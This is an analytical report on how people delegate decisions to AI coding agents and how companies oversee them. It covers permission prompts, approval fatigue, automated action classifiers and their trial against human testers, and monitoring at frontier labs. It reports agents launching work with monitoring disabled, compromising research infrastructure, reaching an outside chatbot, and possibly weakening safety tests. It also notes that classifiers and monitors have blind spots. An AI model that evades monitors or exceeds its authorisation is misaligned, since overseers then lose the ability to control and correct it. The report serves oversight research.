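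How much autonomy developers give agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy, from close supervision to independent work, they gave agents in each of 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Developers were least likely to give agents high autonomy in planning (34% did) and most likely to in testing (53%). Anthropic found a much wider gap between planning and execution decisions, but the two results are consistent because testing also involves planning decisions, such as what to test and when to stop.

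Default settings also affect delegation. Claude Code starts by asking for approval of each action, so users who change this setting can mostly only move towards more automation. Part of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from people matching the setting to preferences they already had. Cursor, which makes a code editor, provided a natural experiment when it made its agent the default. Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that companies then merged 39% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This is good evidence that a default can change how much work gets done with an agent, but it does not measure who made the decisions.

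The mix of tasks also changed. In Anthropic's June study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. If agents made, for example, 20% of the planning decisions in repairs and 40% in everything else, the drop in repairs alone would raise their overall share of these decisions from 33% to 36%. A shift in tasks could therefore produce a small rise, but probably not a large one, even if people delegated no more on any given task.

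To isolate the effect of a better model, researchers would have to assign models at random, or follow the same people on similar tasks before and after a release while keeping the settings fixed. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters came closest. He assigned the AI's accuracy at random and found that people followed the more accurate AI more often. The coding logs are consistent with that result but can't confirm it. In the logs, people using the same models differ widely in how much they delegate, which suggests that agents' share of decisions would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving.

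Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and someone who would have to redo the work half the time may have good reason not to hand it over.

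### What people say they want

Logs record what people do with the products available to them, which may not be what they would prefer. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about tasks in their own jobs and 52 AI experts about the same tasks. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Both groups rated each task on a five-level Human Agency Scale.

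| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent does the task alone |
| H2 | Minimal input, which helps the agent do its best |
| H3 | Equal partner; together they outperform either alone |
| H4 | Input that the agent needs to complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the agent cannot function |

Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about 26%. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

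Shao and colleagues describe these as the levels workers desired, but they asked workers how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively. A worker could choose H3 because she wanted to stay involved or because she thought the AI would fail without her. Workers' disagreement with the experts may therefore be partly about what AI can do. H3 is also based on the assumption that a person and an agent do better together than either does alone, which on average has not been true in experiments.

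Workers separately rated how much they would want an AI to do a task if it could do all of it. Their average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, even after they had been prompted to think about job loss and enjoyment. These ratings were only weakly related to what the experts thought AI could do (a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed. If people acted on these preferences, they would hand some tasks to better models quickly and others slowly or not at all.

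In early 2025, the experts rated most of a computer programmer's tasks H1 but most of an information technology project manager's tasks H4. Anthropic later measured a similar division. A person who uses a coding agent hands over much of the programmer's job but keeps much of the project manager's.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended the question to everyday life in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Participants considered nine situations, each from a different area of life, and said how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it. They wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. Support was highest for travel and communication and lowest for mental health and emotional support.

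Trust in the AI was by far the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. On a five-point scale, each extra point of trust went with about half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated, and those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less. Privacy concerns made no independent difference. The survey can't show whether using AI or wanting automation came first, since people who like automation may have tried it earlier.

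Wheeler and colleagues concluded that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or has the last word. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The written answers support human involvement more clearly than human control. About 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% for the AI to carry out the task, but only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. Some people may not have mentioned that right because they took it for granted.

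Coding-agent users keep most planning decisions and hand over most execution. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half called for firm limits, visible activity or reversible actions, which better models alone would not provide.

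Stated wishes can also change with use, in either direction. Researchers followed 875 store managers as they repeatedly decided whether to delegate tasks to an AI system. They inferred how each manager's willingness to delegate changed from the manager's choices, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats willingness as an unobserved state. Managers who recognised what the AI could do became more willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. Managers' willingness affected how they judged the AI, which in turn affected their willingness the next time.

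This feedback could make small early differences between people grow into large ones. A manager who stops using the AI has few chances to see it improve, while one who relies on it heavily keeps finding new uses. Managers who were more willing to use the AI also tended to perform better, although good managers may have been quicker to recognise a useful system. If coding-agent users behave the same way, the average share of decisions they hand over could rise even as some people hand over almost everything and others take decisions back.

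## From approving each action to automatic approval, 2026

Until 2026, users of coding agents vetoed individual actions mainly through permission prompts. Prompts are useful only if people read them, and by 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had evidence that many users didn't. Both companies built automated reviewers to answer the prompts in the user's place, and Anthropic then made its reviewer the default.

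### How permission prompts wore out

When Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer in March 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. The user can allow the action once, allow it and stop similar prompts, or refuse.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March, reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

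Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands to run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule gives the agent almost as much freedom as the first, because the agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything. If both percentages are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote rules had removed most of the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed altogether.

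OpenAI saw similar habits among users of its agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe users who turned off all restrictions and a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who allowed any command beginning with "python". They add that some people approve commands because they lack the expertise to judge them, a problem that paying more attention would not fix.

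A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. The rise from 93% to 97% could have several causes, such as better agents proposing fewer bad actions.

Reading every prompt carefully may not be worth the time. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and needs approval only to go outside it. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval, and the automated reviewer refused seven. A person who spent 30 seconds on each request would read for six hours to find about seven worth refusing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, someone who adds so little by checking should check very little. That is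 sensible when a bad action is easy to undo, but not when one of the seven would delete a company's data.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the prompts with a second AI model, the classifier, which reviews actions before Claude carries them out. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because the user can check and reverse edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier.

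The review has two stages. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower check in which the model reasons about the action. Anthropic tested the review on 10,000 real actions by agents its staff were using. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier has to judge both what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved.

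When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval.

Some of the remaining prompts no longer wait indefinitely. In September, Anthropic changed the prompt for dangerous file deletions so that it refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes, which lets unattended sessions continue. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, the action goes ahead if nobody objects in time.

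Auto mode can affect planning as well as execution. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Those questions often offer a choice between approaches, so a user who turns on auto mode to avoid approving shell commands may also get fewer chances to decide what to build.

### How automatic approval became the default

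Auto mode was optional at first. Anthropic extended it to the individual Pro plan in May 2026 and, in June, to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. From August, it became the default for more and more people.

| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode became the default |
|---|---|
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through other cloud providers, or with usage reporting turned off |
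| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code editor sessions on every plan and provider |
| Late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The October change extended automatic approval well beyond programming. On 16 September, Anthropic had merged its chat product with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Vonk (2026) noted in *Cowork and chat become one Claude* that Manual was still the default in the combined app. Anthropic announced the switch to auto mode about five weeks later. On 4 November, it made a similar automatic policy the default for the built-in tools of new agents that developers set up with Claude Code's guide. In early December, Anthropic still listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions.

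These are defaults, so a user who has chosen another mode keeps it, and anyone can switch back to Manual. But many people never change a default, and since August users have had to opt in to the prompts rather than opt out of them.

OpenAI introduced its version, Auto-review, in April. A separate agent judges each request to leave the sandbox, while the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user would have faced three interruptions instead of 720. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

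A Codex user can tell the agent to retry an action that the reviewer refused. The reviewer takes her approval into account when it checks the retry, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. A company can set part of that policy for all its staff. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. In some cases, then, a user can no longer approve an action simply by saying yes, and part of her formal authority has passed to whoever writes the policy.

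### The trial of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command was safe. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

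The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
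| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and the classifier allowed it, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 937, or 89.0%, so adding the person raises the share stopped by about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the classifier to a person working alone raises it by 76 percentage points.

In Ciancarini and Pareschi's terms, the synergy is close to zero. Even this calculation favors people in one respect, because it counts every dangerous command they stopped but leaves out any harmless ones they might have refused by mistake.

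The testers caught 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (six of 116). If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked more innocent than others to both people and the classifier. The testers' overall catch rate, though low, therefore overstates how much they would add to the classifier.

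The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

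Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, because even early on the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, not known enough to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

### How far the result applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want a good result. It reports that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which is some protection against bias, but the choice of commands could still have favoured the classifier. A "clearly dangerous" command is probably easier for a classifier to catch than many real ones. In Anthropic's March test on 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its user's authorisation, the classifier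 missed 17%, compared with 11% in the trial. Still, biased selection is unlikely to account for the gap between the testers and the classifier, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to close it.

A more serious objection is that the testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk. They also lacked the private knowledge that a real user has about her project.

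This matters because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Unlike a tester working on an assigned task, the user knows what she meant, so she is well placed to correct this kind of mistake if she reads the prompt.

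The six extra catches are therefore a poor estimate of what an attentive owner would add. If she caught 80% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the combined catch rate would rise from 89.0% to about 97.8%. The 80% is an invented figure to illustrate how much depends on her attention. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The trial is evidence that few people review that carefully by default, but it does not show that careful review is useless.

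Anthropic also studied people doing their own work, using a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This fits the trial, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who keep Manual mode may do so because their work is riskier. The flagging could also have made the auto mode group look safer than it was, if the safety systems flagged sessions in which the classifier had already blocked the harmful action.

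Dangerous requests are also much rarer in practice than in a trial where every tester sees one. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent takes 10,000 actions that need review. At the trial's rates, a person would stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions and the classifier would stop about nine. If the classifier also blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in March, it stops about 40 of those, so roughly four-fifths of its blocks are mistakes. That is tolerable because the agent can usually just try again after a mistaken block. But if a person had to examine all 49 blocks, the large share of mistakes would soon give them another reason to stop reading the requests.

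Rarity probably makes real users less alert than the testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them. The older experiments on complacency also suggest this. Lower alertness could offset the extra care that people take with their own files, but the trial can't show which effect is larger.

Anthropic tested people and the classifier separately, so the combined figure of 89.6% rests on the assumption that people would behave the same with a classifier as without one. They might approve more readily if they believed a machine had already checked the command, or they might read more carefully because they would see only a few prompts, each about something the classifier had flagged as suspicious. Results were better early in a session, which gives some support to the second possibility.

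In Anthropic's auto mode, though, the user normally sees no prompt for an action that the classifier allows. She could stop the six commands that the testers caught only if she happened to be watching and interrupted in time. The realistic total for auto mode is therefore 937 plus whatever she notices. In red-team exercises, where people deliberately look for weaknesses, the reviewers built by both companies approved some actions they should have refused.

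### Why people reject plans more often than commands

The same users who refused 3% of individual actions rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they were not just saying yes out of habit. But the two percentages measure different things, because users who turn down a plan in Claude Code choose "No, keep planning" and then tell Claude what to change. Many rejections are therefore requests for a revision, and some may only add a detail to a plan the user mostly liked.

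A plan also contains many decisions, and an objection to any one of them is enough to send it back. Suppose that a user objects to each decision with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. The chance that she rejects a plan with n decisions is then

1 − 0.97ⁿ

which reaches 39% when n is about 16. A user could thus reject 39% of plans without examining each decision any more closely than she examines a command. This doesn't show that she reads plans no more carefully, but the gap between 3% and 39% is not enough to show that she does.

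Other evidence makes it more likely that people pay more attention to plans. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, users often interrupted the agent just after it finished a plan. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues intervened more over misunderstood tasks and poor approaches than over risky commands.

There are good reasons for this. The user sees a plan once, before the work starts, when changing course is easy. The plan is usually written in ordinary language, and the user is the best judge of whether it describes what she wants. A shell command comes up in the middle of the work, often looks like dozens of earlier ones, and may require technical knowledge to understand. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, a minute spent reviewing a plan is likely to change the result more than a minute spent reviewing a command.

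However, nobody planted flaws in the plans, so the 39% shows that people are willing to disagree but not whether they notice problems. A user could send back a plan because she dislikes a file name and miss a serious security problem in the same document.

When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first menu option is normally to let Claude carry it out in auto mode, which reinforces the division between planning and execution. The plan may then be the last thing she reviews before she sees the finished work. This focuses her attention where she can contribute most, but she depends on the classifier for anything the plan doesn't mention.

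Many dangerous actions are of that kind, because an agent chooses them only when it reaches a particular step or meets an obstacle. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use of Claude, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role that granted full administrative control of the account. A plan to "provide read-only billing access" would have looked fine to a reviewer. The classifier caught the mistake by comparing the role Claude chose with the original request.

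## Near-total delegation inside AI companies, 2026

The companies that build coding agents delegate more to them than most of their customers do, as the Codex logs showed for OpenAI. Much of this work is AI research and development, so the agents are helping to build their successors.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide what the companies are delegating into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to pursue and what to approve. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety problems, and want governments to demand more information about all three. Their figures come mostly from the companies' own publications. They conclude that delegation has gone furthest in doing the work and least far in deciding. The evidence supports that order, although some of the figures show less than they first appear to.

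### Code and running time

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Pistillo and colleagues quote a November announcement in which Anthropic put the figure above 90%.

The percentage of code that Claude writes does not show how much less code people write, because the total has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. People probably typed far less than that, since the remainder includes code that other programs generated, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

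Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, raised in a LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Kwa, is that a team may use the extra code to test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

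OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. By November the ratio was 5.7, according to a later OpenAI report that Pistillo and colleagues cite. However, an agent's running time, like the number of actions it takes, does not show who made the decisions.

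### AL0 to AL5

A more useful measure would account for how much direction a person gives. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists over sixty tasks in AI research and development, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task on a six-step scale, now known as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Division of the task |
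|---|---|
| AL0 | The AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | The AI is handy now and then, for example to look something up |
| AL2 | The AI speeds up parts of the task; the person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | The AI does large pieces under close direction; the person makes the choices and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | The AI does most of the task from a broad request; the person supervises, corrects and approves |
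| AL5 | The AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

AL4 approaches near-total delegation of a single task. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would have taken a person two or three days. The example would probably count as AL4 because the engineer supplied only the problem. At AL3, she would have told Claude which settings to test.

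*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the scale to Anthropic's own research and development. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. No measured part of the work had reached AL5. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3, with people still closely directing it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the company will publish its measures regularly.

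IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

The rise from under 1% to 26% overstates how abruptly automation increased, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. Suppose the automation levels of all tasks follow a bell curve. If 26% of the work lies above the AL4 line and 90% above the AL3 line, the standard deviation is about half a level. A curve of the same width with only 1% above the AL4 line would sit about 0.9 levels lower. On these assumptions, the average task moved up by a little less than one level in six months, which is still fast on a six-level scale.

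Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The definition of AL4 requires a person to approve the results but not to examine them, so the scale can't show who has real authority.

For the same reason, the 26% does not show that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy, though Pistillo and colleagues infer this in their summary. A company could reach 26% by delegating only debugging, data preparation and similar work, and later in the report they acknowledge that people still make the major decisions.

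Their stronger point is that an average doesn't show how agents' work is spread across projects. Agents could lead 26% of the tasks in every research project, with people involved in all of them, or they could lead every task in 26% of the projects and none in the others, with people only supervising that quarter of the research. Anthropic has published only the average, which would be the same in both cases. Epoch AI's list also omits some decisions that matter for safety, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

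### One transcript in a million

Reviewers check an agent's work for both poor quality and harmful behaviour. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can be merged. When Anthropic applied this kind of review to past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past its engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai.

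Separate AI monitors look for harmful behaviour. One kind checks actions before agents carry them out. According to IT之家, it examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another kind reads the transcripts of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

Anthropic does not give the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the rate of flagging, which is one or two in every thousand:

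100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million

100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

People therefore review about 50 of the 50 to 100 million transcripts produced each week, or one in every one to two million. The estimate covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

Pistillo and colleagues describe this figure too broadly as the share of agent activity that people review. It counts the transcripts that monitors pass to human reviewers and leaves out the engineers who read their own agents' work all day. Engineers are likely to notice if an agent breaks their program, but the separate review exists for problems they are less likely to notice, such as an agent quietly weakening a safety test.

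AI systems have also filtered and summarised the 50 transcripts, so a person should find much more in them than in 50 picked at random. But the human reviewers depend on the filter, because they can't correct a mistake in a transcript they never see. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws to test the reviewers.

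The number of transcripts people read is partly a choice about cost. If one transcript takes ten minutes, reading 50 million a week would require over 200,000 full-time reviewers, which no company could employ. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would require about 420, though that would still be expensive, and many agent transcripts are too long to read in ten minutes.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's published figures that monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions for review. This is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the two companies may define a session or a review differently.

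A person who notices a problem must still understand it and stop it, which can take hours. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody ended the run for another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues worry that a serious incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. This example is too pessimistic because a company would surely assign more people in an emergency, as they partly concede. Anthropic's monitors already raise 20 times that many flags every week, and nobody reads most of them. A more likely danger is that reviewers would struggle to find the few important flags among the rest.

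Monitors can flag problems only while they are running. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents launched work with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring. A monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it checks, especially when both use the same model.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of waiting

As agents get faster, people take up a growing share of the time that a project needs. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the general principle in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a computer could run with several processors. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the speed-up of the whole job is

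1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose people spend 100 hours on a research project, 90 on work that agents could do and 10 on choosing and approving. The table shows what happens if agents take over the 90 hours of work. The last column shows the share of the remaining time the company would save by also handing over half of the choosing and approving.

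| Agents' speed compared with people | Hours for the project | Human share of those hours | Time saved by handing over five more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 18% | 5% |
| 10 times | 19 | 53% | 24% |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 92% | 45% |

The people do the same ten hours of work in every row. A manager gains little by cutting that time when the agents are slow, but when they are very fast, she could nearly halve the length of the project by giving up half of the human decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a person gains less from checking an agent's work as the agent improves. By Amdahl's law, each hour of checking also holds up more work as the agents get faster. Both effects give the manager more reason to delegate.

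Human code review has already become a bottleneck in this way at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues also quote *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, the company's October 2026 study of its own workforce, which found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. An agent that works for only two hours of a ten-hour session would finish five times as fast without the wait.

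That calculation depends on why the session is idle. A session may stay open overnight while its user sleeps. If six of the eight idle hours fall at night, quicker replies during the day could save at most two hours, and the job would finish only 1.25 times as fast. Counting nights therefore makes people seem slower to reply during the day than they are. It does not weaken the incentive to remove them, because an agent that needed no reply could also work through the night. Other idle hours may come from finished sessions that nobody has closed, and removing the person from those would save no time.

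A user can also recover the lost time by running agents in parallel, answering one while another waits. If she keeps five such sessions going and can reply to all of them, together they do as much work per hour as a single agent that never waits. Running agents in parallel does not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

The fivefold figure also assumes that the agent would do equally well without the replies. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If an agent working alone succeeded half the time and someone had to restart the job after each failure, it would need two attempts on average, and the gain would fall from five times to 2.5 times. Researchers may also have to wait for computing power, which OpenAI expects to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

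Even with these corrections, the pressure to delegate is probably strong, and competition adds to it. Anthropic has written that an early advantage could become a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. A company might accept slower progress in exchange for more careful review, but only if its rivals did the same. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

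### What people still do

According to OpenAI's September report, people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. This is consistent with people still making the main decisions, but it is weak evidence because an important decision can take very little text. An agent could choose the next model's design in one sentence and then write a million lines of code to carry it out.

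A safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a clearer example of people setting the direction. The question was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000.

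The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which determined what the agents would count as progress. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so people still had to judge how much weight to give a score of 97%.

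People also make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened the controls.

When people decide to restrict AI work, the effect can be narrow. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power going to them fell by 59.2% in the following week. Use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that fall, so the company as a whole was doing almost as much training and experimentation as before.

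The rest of the human work is mostly managing agents. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a growing number ran four or more agents at once. Researchers corrected the agents when a long task went wrong, but spent less time helping one another. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

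It is less clear which decisions the companies would refuse to delegate. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it was considering human review and approval of certain decisions, but did not specify which ones. Unless a company lists those decisions, it could delegate one after another without ever breaking a commitment.

### How reliable the companies' figures are

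An AI company chooses what to measure, holds the data and decides what to publish. Anthropic used Claude to rate how much of the company's work Claude does, and if the model overrates its own role, a second copy will probably make the same mistake. The company's motives may also bias the result, though the direction is unclear because a high figure could attract investors but worry regulators.

Surveying staff also has problems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier company report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence of the risk. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own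 research showing that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

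Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which makes them more credible than a company's own announcement, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them.

The assessment also showed how much a company's wording can matter. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Its public August report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated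 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

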